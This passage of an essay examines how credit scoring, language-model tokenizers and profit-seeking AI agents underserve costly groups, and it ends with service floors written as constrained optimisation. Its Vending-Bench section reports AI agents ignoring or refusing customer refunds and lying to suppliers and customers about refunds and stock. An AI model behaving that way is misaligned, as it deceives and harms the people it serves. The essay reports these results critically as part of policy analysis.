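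Suppose a lender rates applicants out of 100, approves anyone it estimates at 60 or more, and knows that the average applicant's true rating is 50. Two people each score 70, and 70 is the true rating of both. V is 100. The first has a long credit history, so N is 25, w is 0.8 and the lender's estimate is 66. The second has little credit history, so N is 150, w is 0.4 and the estimate is 58. The lender approves the first and rejects the second, who would have needed a score of 75 to be approved.

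Noise can sometimes help applicants. If the average were 70, a thin file would help a weak applicant by hiding the weakness. Noise does more harm in groups where the typical applicant falls below the threshold, and lenders approved only 36% to 37% of low-income and minority applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data.

To estimate how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky borrowers were at the edge of approval. They used the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators examine how well banks serve all parts of their communities. Banks lend more in eligible areas shortly before an examination, so the researchers could measure default rates on the extra loans banks make when they become slightly more lenient. They put these rates into their model and calculated how approvals would change if everyone's score were equally precise.

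| Applicants | Approved with actual scores | Approved with equally precise scores |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 37.4% | 45.4% |
| Non-minority | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Low-income | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Higher-income | 53.5% | 53.5% |

The gap between minority and non-minority applicants fell from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that better information would remove about half the disparity for disadvantaged groups. The claim does not hold for low-income applicants, whose gap fell only from 17.8 points to 17.0, partly because the model showed much less extra noise to remove. The standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for non-minority ones, but only about 1.2 times as high for low-income applicants as for the rest.

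Blattner and Nelson also estimated wrongful rejections, meaning refusals of people whom a fully informed lender would accept. For minority applicants, these fell from 9.7% to 6.0%. For low-income applicants, they apparently rose from 6.2% to 8.6%, but this may be a labelling error, because the rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful approval swap for non-minority and higher-income applicants even though their scores had not changed. If the labels on the two rows are reversed, wrongful rejections of low-income applicants fell to 5.5%.

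The model also assumes perfect competition between lenders and leaves out interest rates, so a borrower who gets a loan on bad terms counts as a success. Its estimates for low-income applicants are less certain because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to them. The direction of the minority result is convincing, but the exact figure of one half depends on the model.

### Costly to serve and costly to assess

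An islander is costly to serve even with better data. Someone with a thin credit file may be cheap to serve but costly to assess. The lender would profit from the loan if it could tell that the person would repay.

Suppose 100 people with thin files apply for a loan. The lender earns $100 from each one who repays and loses $400 on each one who defaults. If 70 would repay and 30 would default, lending to all of them would lose $5,000, so the lender would reject everyone. Now suppose the lender could identify the 70 by checking each applicant's rent payments. At $20 a check, it would spend $2,000, earn $7,000 and make a profit of $5,000. The 70 would get loans without any subsidy.

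If each check cost $80, the lender would lose $1,000 and go back to rejecting everyone. A government could then pay $1,000 towards the checks or $5,000 to cover the losses on lending to all 100. Subsidizing the checks would cost less and spare 30 people a debt they can't repay. A rule that only required more approvals would not help the lender choose among applicants.

Lenders may not pay for enough of this information themselves. A bank that lends to someone with a thin file bears the risk, but its rivals can then read the repayment record in that person's credit report. Rejection also keeps the file thin. Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit can later produce unequal credit reports, which then lead to more rejections.

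The results suggest that the two disadvantaged groups need different remedies. Better information helped minority applicants a great deal, which means that many of them were costly to assess. It did little for low-income applicants, whose higher risk of default seems to explain more of the gap. Some loans to low-income applicants would lose money even if the lender knew everything about the borrower, and somebody would have to subsidise them. A minimum standard for credit would have to treat these two cases differently, or it could pay lenders to make loans that harm borrowers.

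### Rural borrowers, branches and online lenders

Blattner and Nelson do not report separate results for rural applicants, who may have thin credit files or need loans that are expensive to arrange. A farmer may have taken out few past loans, and a small loan in a remote county may require someone to travel there to value the property.

Closing a bank branch could make rural borrowers harder to assess. When Blattner and Nelson removed everything except the credit score from their model, wrongful rejections of low-income applicants rose from 6.2% to 12.6%, and those of minority applicants from 9.7% to 14.0%. The information they removed included applicants' debts, their home equity, and what loan officers learn from dealing with customers in person. A closure threatens only the last of these, which the model does not separate from the others, so the figures give a rough upper limit on the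 damage.

A closure can also weaken a bank's legal incentive to lend. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, a bank gets credit for loans in poorer areas where it has a branch and takes deposits. After it leaves, loans to low-income people there still count, but other loans in the area may not. The rise in lending before examinations suggests this incentive matters to banks. The Act applies to institutions with insured deposits, so it does not cover an online lender that takes no deposits.

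Online lenders might still widen access, because better software can extract more information from the same credit reports. Blattner and Nelson's best machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.814 for low-income applicants, compared with 0.744 for VantageScore in the same test. That is close to VantageScore's 0.830 for higher-income applicants. Better algorithms barely narrow the gap between groups, as Blattner and Nelson emphasise, but a low-income borrower may care more about the accuracy of their own assessment.

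A more accurate model does not guarantee more loans, since it also identifies more people who would default. Blattner and Nelson cite a 2020 warning by Fuster and colleagues that machine learning can reduce overall approval rates for disadvantaged groups. They also cite a 2019 finding by Bartlett and colleagues that online lenders' systems still produced different loan terms for different groups. For rural borrowers, the result would depend on who applies, how much the software can learn about them, and whether they have a good enough connection to apply online.

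### Rural outcomes under deployed systems

The newest pricing audits are poorly suited to finding neglect of rural people. The researchers compared shoppers at the same store, or riders on the same route, to rule out ordinary reasons for a price difference. This method is good at detecting personalised pricing, but it cannot detect a system that charges everyone in a remote town too much, because all the volunteers on that route would see the same high fare. The Staples test could detect differences between places, but it is 14 years old and covered only one retailer's website.

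People who receive no offer are even harder to study. About 28% of The Markup's address searches found no service from the company being checked, and the reporters had to leave those addresses out when they compared speeds. Some of those households could buy from another provider, but perhaps not all. Similarly, credit data on rejected applicants leave out people who never apply because they expect to be rejected.

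To measure rural neglect, researchers would need to send identical requests from many rural and urban addresses, record prices, refusals and delays, and repeat the requests over several months. They could do this from outside the company. To tell whether a price covers a long drive or exploits a lack of competition, they would also need to know what each customer costs to serve, and only the company has those figures.

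## Whether AI assistants and agents underserve people, and whether they are essential

Researchers have run a similar experiment on AI assistants, varying the user's language instead of the address. They give a model the same text or question in many languages and compare the cost and quality of the results. Language is a poor guide to how remote someone is, but these comparisons do show what happens to people whom a company finds harder to serve.

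### The cost of a message

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge developers by the token. The tokenizer that splits the text is trained mainly on English, so it breaks most other languages into more pieces. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran translations of the same news articles through seven tokenizers in current use. French needed 31% to 58% more tokens than English, and the median language needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many, depending on the tokenizer.

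| Tokens needed, relative to English | OpenAI | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Google (Gemma 3) | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.79 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Even at a uniform price per token, the same text therefore costs more in some languages than in others, because the number of tokens depends on the language. British postage before 1840 similarly rose with the number of sheets in a letter.

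*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured tokens per word in African languages, using the tokenizer that GPT-5 uses. The median language cost 1.88 times as much per word as English, and Amharic, which is widely spoken in Ethiopia, cost 7.36 times as much. By this estimate, a bank's customer service assistant that costs $183,000 a year to run in English would cost $1.35 million in Amharic. The gap for a whole message is probably smaller, because Amharic often puts into one word what English spreads over several.

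Agents widen the dollar gap between languages because many of them resend the whole conversation at every step. Serval simulated an agent that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn, under a Google price list that doubles the rate for prompts above 200,000 tokens. The French conversation passed 200,000 tokens on its 29th turn and the English one on its 41st. From turn 29 through turn 40, each turn cost 2.8 times as much in French as in English. The simulation assumes that the provider doesn't store earlier turns and charge less for them. Such a discount would shrink the difference.

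Under a flat subscription, the provider bears this cost. Suppose an assistant costs $3 a month to run for a typical English speaker and $21 for an Amharic speaker who asks the same questions. If everyone pays $20 a month, the Amharic speaker is an unprofitable user, like the islander in the parcel example. These studies count tokens and do not test whether any company gives such users less service.

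Unlike the distance to Shetland, the extra cost depends largely on the developer's choices. Meta enlarged its tokenizer's vocabulary between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, and the average ratio for the two languages in Ethiopic script fell from 9.26 to 3.24. Google's Gemma 4 cut the ratio for Amharic to 2.47. In a controlled experiment with small French and English tokenizers, Serval found that raising the French share of the training text from zero to 25% cut the ratio for French from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. Commercial tokenizers must divide their vocabulary among many more languages, so their trade-offs are harder.

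Free models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but about 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two models that anyone can download. Someone who runs one of those models at home in Bengali to avoid paying for each message gets slower answers than an English user and can give the model less text at once.

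### The quality of the answer

A model can perform much worse in one language than in another that costs about the same to process. Somide cites tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in which Wolof and Swahili needed almost the same number of tokens per word, but the model averaged 37% in Wolof and 74% in Swahili.

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had more than 50 newer models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated strongly (0.86) with each language's share of the text on the web. The average for low-resource languages, which have little text to train on, has risen from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases. The best models score about 0.74 in those languages and 0.85 in high-resource ones. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a similar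 gap for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 93.0 on high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The second-best model on the low-resource languages scored 64.4.

Such gaps matter more in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, and their average accuracy was lower in each of the other eight languages than in English. The best non-proprietary model, a version of Qwen3, was 21.7 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six higher-resource languages.

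Users may not notice when a model is weak in their language, since models can write fluently in a language without mastering it. Burkert and colleagues found that most models did little better than chance at spotting grammatical errors that linguists had chosen for their difficulty, and tended to accept faulty sentences. Users also cannot rely on a company's list of supported languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that claims of language support predict performance least well for the hardest low-resource languages.

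This neglect comes mostly from a lack of data, as with the dialect speakers whose questions a company's system kept getting wrong. The falling costs and rising scores suggest that developers can serve these users better when they try, but it is unclear from the evidence why they haven't done more. Good text in Zulu is scarce, and a company that paid generously for it might still not find enough.

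The evidence on people who seem poorly educated or foreign is older. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested did worse for users with less formal education, weaker English or both. The drop was largest for people with both disadvantages, and Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. Companies have since replaced those models, so the result is a reason to test current ones but doesn't show how they perform.

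Overall adoption figures don't show how many rural people use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the adoption of generative AI at nearly 53%, but that average could be the same whether the remaining 47% lived mostly in the countryside or were spread evenly. A household without a usable internet connection can't use an online assistant, so broadband duties may help rural users more than any duty on AI companies.

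### Agents told to make money

An agent that runs a business often has a profit target, unlike an assistant that answers badly in Zulu. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. It starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. According to BusinessDay, the model is told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

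Early models were often too confused to exploit anyone. In one run in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up unable to stock its machine and emailed people that the business had closed. Current models make thousands of dollars, some of them partly at their customers' expense. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total over six runs of the Arena version, in which several models compete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished first. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by not answering refund requests, since it saw no clear penalty.

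This fits the definition of neglect, because a customer with a faulty product had become a cost and nothing in the objective made a refund worth paying. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a run, roughly 1% of what the better models earn in a simulated year, so even a very small saving can lead an optimiser to neglect people.

The pattern continued in September 2026, when Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 5.5 refused customer refunds and that Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Opus 5.5 finished with an average of $9,235 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, well behind GPT-6 Sol at $14,428. GPT-6 Sol, however, lied to suppliers and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.

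A profit target doesn't always produce this behaviour, though. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had lied about paying refunds but that Opus 4.8 did not. Opus 5 and 5.5 then withheld refunds again. How a company trains its model matters as well as what the operator asks for, and good conduct in one version doesn't guarantee good conduct in the next.

The simulation also leaves out much of what restrains a real shop, such as bad reviews, disputed card payments and consumer law. Opus 5 could report problems to its managers, but it only ever got an automatic reply. A business that penalized its agent for ignoring customers might see very different results.

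Real customers have exposed the opposite weakness. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts how journalists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom talked an agent that ran a shop into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Such an agent is generous mainly to people who are good at persuading it. Someone who writes haltingly, or doesn't know that haggling is possible, would presumably pay full price.

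In December 2026 Andon Labs published a test in which AI agents ran businesses with real money and had to meet some minimum standards. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, under rules that required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists only 12 sales among them, far too few to tell how the agents would treat a customer who is expensive to serve.

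### A direct test of neglect

None of these tests shows how an agent treats people who are predictably expensive to serve. In Vending-Bench, for example, all customers use the same machine, and any of them may get a faulty can. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that benchmarks score AI sellers mainly on the money they accumulate. An agent that dropped its costliest customers would therefore score higher.

A direct test could use the parcel business. An agent would run it for a simulated year, with 900 mainland customers and 100 islanders, a fixed price of £5, and control over schedules and complaints. Researchers would assign names, writing styles and order histories at random, so that only the cost of delivery distinguished the two groups. The agent would run the business under three sets of conditions:

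1. It has to maximise profit, with no other rule.
2. It has to maximise profit, but a subsidy of £10 makes each island parcel as profitable as a mainland one.
3. It has to maximise profit while delivering every parcel within five days.

The researchers would record refusals, delivery times and the share of complaints that the agent resolved. If islanders received worse service under the first condition but not the second, that would point to neglect. Worse service under both might come from how the model handles unfamiliar place names. The third condition would test whether a minimum standard works, and whether the agent meets the deadline by making island service worse in some other way. Agents' decisions vary from run to run, so each condition would need many repetitions. Human managers should do the same job for comparison, because they might abandon the islanders just as quickly.

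### The four factors applied to an assistant

Premise 1 is about which AI services matter enough to need a minimum standard. The FCC weighs the factors in section 254(c)(1) when it decides what universal service includes. Those factors can serve as a test for AI services too, but only by analogy, because an assistant is not a telecommunications service.

Factor A is whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety. *Public Utility for What?*, a 2026 law review article by Cohen, points out that people already use assistants for many purposes, including health questions. But a useful service becomes essential only when people who lack it lose something important. Today, someone without an assistant can usually still telephone a doctor, read a website or ask a librarian. If a benefits office closed its telephone line and left a chatbot as the only way to apply, the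 chatbot would be essential for claimants, even if a general assistant remained optional for everyone else.

Factor B is whether a substantial majority of residential customers have chosen the service in the market. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. Stanford HAI's 53% is a majority but hardly a substantial one, and many users pay nothing, so their use is weaker evidence of demand than a telephone subscription was. Adoption is growing quickly, so this factor may soon be met. The factor would still have the same flaw it has for telephones, because people whose languages the models handle badly have less reason to sign up, and their absence would count against helping them.

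Factor C is whether carriers are deploying the service in public telecommunications networks. Read literally, this excludes an assistant, because it runs in a company's data centre and only reaches its users over a network. But the factor's sensible purpose is to avoid ordering companies to supply something that hardly exists yet, and an assistant easily passes that test. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced ones by a year or less.

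Factor D, the public interest, depends mostly on what a duty would add. Companies already offer free assistants to win users, much as rival telephone companies once competed to expand into rural America. A duty that named one company as the provider could weaken that competition. For now, the case for a universal right to a general assistant looks weak. Factor A is most likely to change that, because it depends on how many offices, schools and clinics stop offering other ways to reach them.

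### Access to an assistant and treatment by an agent

The test gives a different result for an agent that controls credit, transport or care. Patients don't subscribe to a hospital's scheduling agent or choose the software that dispatches an ambulance. They need the service the software controls, which may be essential even if few people have ever used a chatbot. To set a minimum for patient transport, a legislature would only have to decide whether patient transport is essential, not whether AI is, just as it would if human dispatchers did the job.

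Access to an assistant does little for people whom a company's agent neglects because serving them is unprofitable. Suppose a village has free use of the best assistant in the world, and a transport company's agent has stopped sending cars there. The assistant could help residents write good complaints, but if the agent works as Opus 5 did, it will ignore the complaints because answering them is unprofitable too.

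OpenAI's "Right to AI" and the proposal for federal AI tokens both aim to widen access to AI. They could help a Bengali student who can't afford a good assistant, but they would not help a borrower whom a lender's system rejects or a patient whom an algorithm puts at the bottom of a list. Premise 1 is therefore much stronger for agents that control access to services people already need than for assistants.

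### Utility regulation and public provision

Some legal scholars would go further and regulate AI as a public utility. Cohen cites Narechania and Sitaraman, Rahman, and work by Ricks and colleagues, which defines utilities as essential, general-purpose services that people use more or less continuously. Utility regulators have traditionally controlled prices and required companies to give access on fair terms. These rules could stop an AI company from refusing customers or charging them unfairly. Regulators would have to define the unit of sale carefully, because a single price per token would lock in the difference in cost between English and Amharic. A price per document would be closer to a uniform postage rate.

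Governments could also provide AI themselves, or pay someone to build it, as many did with telephone networks. A public developer could give priority to languages that earn companies little. But it would face the same trade-offs between languages as companies do. Serval built a tokenizer for French that needed 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's on a final set of French texts, but in separate tests it needed 30% more on Spanish and 38% more on German. A country with several languages would have to choose which citizens' languages to favor.

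Cohen objects that the utility model is mostly about access and too little about how companies build the system and what goes into it. Giving everyone in a region electricity at a fair price, for example, does not determine whether the power comes from coal or the sun. For AI, the neglected input is data. Cohen argues that developers train models on vast collections of data shaped by platforms that track people and reward attention, and that this is partly why models present fiction as fact and sometimes produce amoral or antisocial content. Under a duty of universal access, everyone would receive models with these faults.

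This is a serious objection to a bare right of access. If a Zulu speaker gets a free account but wrong medical answers, the right may even do harm. The objection is weaker against a universal service obligation, which can set standards for quality as well as price. A rule that medical accuracy in Zulu must come within five points of English would force a developer to improve its data or its training, whichever worked. Cohen regards tests of a model's output as "at best, an indirect way" to deal with the data. That is fair, but regulators of post and broadband also work indirectly, by setting the result and leaving the method to the provider.

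Minimum standards do miss harms that affect everyone at once. If one popular model gives a whole country the same slanted account of an issue, no group has received less than the minimum. Cohen's argument is strongest for these harms, which other laws would have to address.

### Falling prices

AI is getting cheaper so fast that a duty to provide access might be outdated before it took effect. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The rate is uncertain. Studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) put it anywhere from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the method.

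Because prices are falling, much of the language gap is a delay. A message in Amharic now costs 7.36 times as much as the same message in English. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the Amharic message will take about nine months to reach today's English price. At the slowest rate, a little over 3-fold a year, it would take about 20 months. No public subsidy scheme is likely to cut prices that quickly. But the price ratio between the languages doesn't shrink by itself, and neither does the gap in accuracy. People who compete with users of the newest models, such as a tenant in a dispute with a landlord, would always be some months behind.

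The price of computing has much less effect on neglect by agents. Suppose the parcel company's agent costs 20p per parcel now and less than 2p a year later. The van and the ferry are no cheaper, so the company still loses about £9 on every island parcel. Cheaper AI could spread the problem, because more companies could afford to hand such decisions to an agent. It should at least make complaints cheaper to answer. Opus 5 ignored refund emails partly to save tokens, which matters less as tokens get cheaper, but a refund still costs the same.

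## How a service floor for an AI agent could be written

A floor constraint has the same form whether an agent delivers parcels, dispatches cars or answers complaints:

maximise E[profit(π)], subject to q_g(π) ≥ f for every group g

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, such as which vehicle to send or which request to refuse. E[profit(π)] is the policy's average profit over the requests that might arrive. Each g is a group of users, such as the residents of one island. q_g(π) is the quality of service that group g gets, which might be the share of its requests that the agent serves, and f is the lowest quality allowed. If groups have different minimums, f becomes f_g.

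Engineers often solve such problems by turning each floor into a price. They add a term for each group to the profit, which gives an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[profit(π)] + Σ λ_g × (q_g(π) − f)

The multiplier λ_g is never negative. If a group's service falls below the floor, the bracket is negative, so the agent loses λ_g for each unit of shortfall. At the right multipliers, the best policy that meets every floor is also among the policies with the highest L. A group that would get more than the minimum anyway has a multiplier of zero. For any other group, the multiplier is the shadow price, the profit the agent gives up when the floor rises by one unit.

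### A dispatch agent with 100 vehicle-hours

Suppose an agent dispatches vehicles for a transport company and has 100 vehicle-hours a day. It receives 180 urban requests, which take half an hour and earn £10 each, and 20 rural requests, which take two hours and earn £12 each. Every request comes from a different person. An urban trip earns £20 per vehicle-hour and a rural trip only £6. An agent that maximises profit therefore serves all 180 urban requests in 90 hours and uses the other 10 hours for five rural trips, making £1,860 in total.

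The agent has met 185 of the 200 requests, or 92.5%. It would pass an average target of 90%, although it refused 75% of rural users. Each refused trip would have covered its own cost, but the agent refused them because the vehicles could earn more in town.

Now suppose the agent has to serve at least 80% of rural requests. Sixteen rural trips take 32 hours, which leaves 68 hours for 136 urban trips. Profit falls to £1,552, and 44 fewer urban passengers get a ride.

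The agent now serves 75.6% of urban requests, so it would fail a floor of 80% that applied to both groups. Meeting that floor would take 104 vehicle-hours. With 100 vehicle-hours, the highest floor the agent could meet for both groups is about 76%. If a legislature sets a floor without checking capacity, the agent could have no lawful policy unless somebody pays for more vehicles.

### The shadow price and the size of a fine

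Each extra rural trip earns £12 but takes two hours, in which the agent could have earned £40 from four urban trips, so the shadow price is £28 per rural trip. The floor adds 11 rural trips to the five the agent would have chosen, which reduces profit by 11 × £28 = £308.

A regulator might instead fine the company for each rural refusal. At £20 a refusal, the agent would still refuse 15 people and pay £300 a day, because that is cheaper than serving them. At £30 it would serve all 20 and have time for only 120 urban trips. Its behaviour would change only once the fine passed £28, and it would then go well past the 80% target. Real rural trips vary in length, so a rising fine would lead the agent to serve the nearest villages first and the most remote ones last.

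The shadow price also changes with demand. If urban fares doubled on a busy night, the shadow price would rise to £68, and a £30 fine that worked in the morning would no longer protect anyone. On a quiet day with spare vehicles, it would be zero. A floor stays the same throughout, so the regulator can set it without knowing the company's costs. The regulator only needs to know whether the company can meet the floor.

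### Equal service and levelling down

Much research on fairness in machine learning instead requires a system to treat groups equally. In the dispatch example, the agent could serve 75% of each group, with 135 urban and 15 rural trips. That leaves 2.5 vehicle-hours idle, enough for five more urban passengers. Carrying them would take nothing from rural users, but it would break the equal-treatment rule because the urban share would be higher. Leaving them unserved is an example of levelling down, which means making one group worse off without helping another.

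*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) traces the problem through American law as well as software. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971, reasoning that the city had no duty to operate a pool. A universal service obligation creates such a duty, so a provider can't comply by withdrawing the service from everyone.

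Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "minimum rate constraints", which are similar to the service floor described here. They tested them on a standard dataset in which a model selects men more often than women. When they enforced equal selection rates, the men's rate fell. When they instead raised the minimum rate, the women's rate rose to match the men's, which did not fall. For the same degree of equality, this second method was usually less accurate. They showed these results on the data they used to fit the model, so the gains could be less consistent on new cases.

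Levelling down has also happened in a large commercial system. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Justice Department by agreeing to make the audience for each housing advert closer in race and sex to the people eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, with Meta's correction switched on for one advert in each pair. By the settlement's measure, the correction worked. In all 18 tests of race, the racial mix was more than 10% off target without the correction and within 10% with it.

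But the corrected adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests of an advert for a hair product, which Meta's system would normally show mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of the advert. The campaigns were small, at $20 each, and were for products other than housing, because running a housing advert without the correction would have broken Meta's rules. The researchers also found that splitting the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, so Meta's method caused avoidable losses.

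The settlement's wording left other gaps that a service floor could share. It counted how many times Meta displayed an advert, not how many people saw it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality. Similarly, a dispatch agent could meet a floor of 16 rural trips by carrying one commuter 16 times. The settlement also let Meta miss the racial target on 19% of adverts. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all displays, so a platform that exempted its largest adverts could leave most of its displays uncorrected.

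A floor can make people worse off too, as it does the 44 urban passengers in the example, but their loss frees the vehicles that rural passengers need. It therefore meets the condition set by Mittelstadt and colleagues, who accept a loss to one group only when it is necessary to improve another group's position.

### Worst-off rules and weighted objectives

A legislature could tell the agent to serve the worst-served group as well as possible, instead of setting a numerical floor. With 100 vehicle-hours, this rule happens to produce the same plan as the 80% rural floor, with 136 urban and 16 rural trips. With 115 vehicle-hours, the floor would still require 16 rural trips, but the worst-served rule would require 18.

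The worst-off rule can always be met, which makes it useful when nobody knows what the company can afford but also makes it a poor legal duty. If the company cut its fleet to 65 vehicle-hours, the agent could serve only half of each group and would still comply with the rule, whereas the same cut would breach a service floor.

A third approach gives the agent a single score that combines efficiency with fairness. *Data-Driven Policies for the Online Ride-Hailing Problem with Fairness* (Ben-Gal and Tzur, 2025) multiplies the number of requests served by one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when every group has the same service rate. In the dispatch example, this score is highest when the agent serves 180 urban and five rural requests, the same as it would for profit alone. Rural users make up only a tenth of demand and each rural trip displaces four urban ones,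 so serving more rural users would reduce inequality too little to make up for the lost urban trips.

Ben-Gal and Tzur also consider doubling or tripling the weight on inequality. In this example, doubling it changes nothing, but tripling it raises rural trips from five to 15. A legislator choosing between double and triple weight would have no easy way to see that most rural passengers' rides depended on the choice.

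Counting passengers doesn't solve the problem either. *Algorithms for the Ridesharing with Profit Constraint Problem* (Gu and Liang, 2023) reverses the usual arrangement by maximising the number of passengers subject to a minimum profit. Urban trips are shorter, so serving the town first would still carry the most people, even though this goal sounds more public-spirited.

| Rule for the agent | Urban trips | Rural trips | Share of rural requests served | Profit |
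|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 180 | 5 | 25% | £1,860 |
| Maximise passengers, with at least £1,500 profit | 180 | 5 | 25% | £1,860 |
| Maximise Ben-Gal and Tzur's score | 180 | 5 | 25% | £1,860 |
| The same score with triple weight on inequality | 140 | 15 | 75% | £1,580 |
| Serve an equal share of each group | 135 | 15 | 75% | £1,530 |
| Maximise the worst-served group's share | 136 | 16 | 80% | £1,552 |
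| Serve at least 80% of rural requests | 136 | 16 | 80% | £1,552 |

### Agents that act over time

The example treats a day as one decision. A real agent decides request by request, and each choice limits the next, since a car that leaves for a village at four o'clock won't be in town for the rush at five. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process. It has states (where the vehicles are and who is waiting), actions (whom to serve), the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action, such as profit. It also has one or more other scores that must each reach a minimum, such as a count of rural passengers served. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that reach every minimum.

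Most algorithms for these problems adjust the policy and the multipliers in turn. In the dispatch example, the multiplier acts as a bonus for each rural trip. The algorithm raises the bonus when the agent misses the floor and lowers it when the agent exceeds the floor. But the agent makes five rural trips when the bonus is below £28 and 20 when it is above, so it may keep switching between the two. If it made 20 trips on 11 days and five on four days, it would average exactly 16 a day. On those four days, rural users would be no better off than without the floor.

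*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that the standard guarantees apply to a random mixture of all the policies the algorithm tried, so any single policy in the mixture may break the constraint. That paper and *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) develop methods whose guarantees cover the final policy, which a company would normally use.

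The agent can also treat people badly while it is still learning. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, count every shortfall in full, with no credit for exceeding the minimum at other times. By that measure, the agent that averages 16 trips has missed 44 required trips in 15 days. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, starts with a safety margin, so it might aim for 18 rural trips when the floor is 16, then lower that target towards 16 as it learns more about demand. It also adds terms that discourage sudden swings in the policy and the multipliers.

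Zuo and colleagues prove that FlexDOME's total shortfall stays nearly constant however long it runs. Earlier methods that also settled on a single policy had proven limits on total shortfall that kept growing with time. The tradeoff is that FlexDOME learns slowly about profit, and the proven limit on its average profit lost per round halves only when the number of rounds increases about 64-fold.

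The proof assumes that some policy can do strictly better than every floor. In the dispatch example, no policy could do that if both groups had an 80% floor. The proof also assumes that patterns of demand don't change. It limits only the expected shortfall in each round, so bad luck can still leave a village without a car on a particular day. Zuo and colleagues tested the algorithm on small problems with a short list of possible states. An agent built on a language model has no such list, because a customer can write any email. For now, these guarantees are relevant to dispatch and routing software but not to most customer-service agents.

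### Floors tested on simulated fleets

*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a universal service rule for a dispatch system. They contrast ride-hailing companies with public transport, which also aims to serve areas of low demand, and they build a minimum level of service access into the agent's objective. They tested this approach on a simulated fleet of 18,000 vehicles in central Shenzhen, using real taxi data.

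The constraint limits how tightly the free vehicles can cluster. A setting of 0 imposes no limit, and a setting of 1 would spread them evenly over the whole area. The software adds a penalty that grows without bound as the fleet approaches the limit, so the agent stays well away from it. In the best case, raising the setting from 0 to 0.5 reduced vehicle use by less than 5%. Performance fell sharply only at very high settings.

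This is encouraging evidence that a moderate floor can be cheap, but central Shenzhen is very different from the Scottish islands. Demand in central Shenzhen was already so balanced that a fleet did reasonably well without any repositioning. In the dispatch example, where rural trips take four times as long, the floor cost 17% of profit. The constraint also applies only to the overall spread of free vehicles, so it doesn't guarantee a car in any particular neighbourhood.

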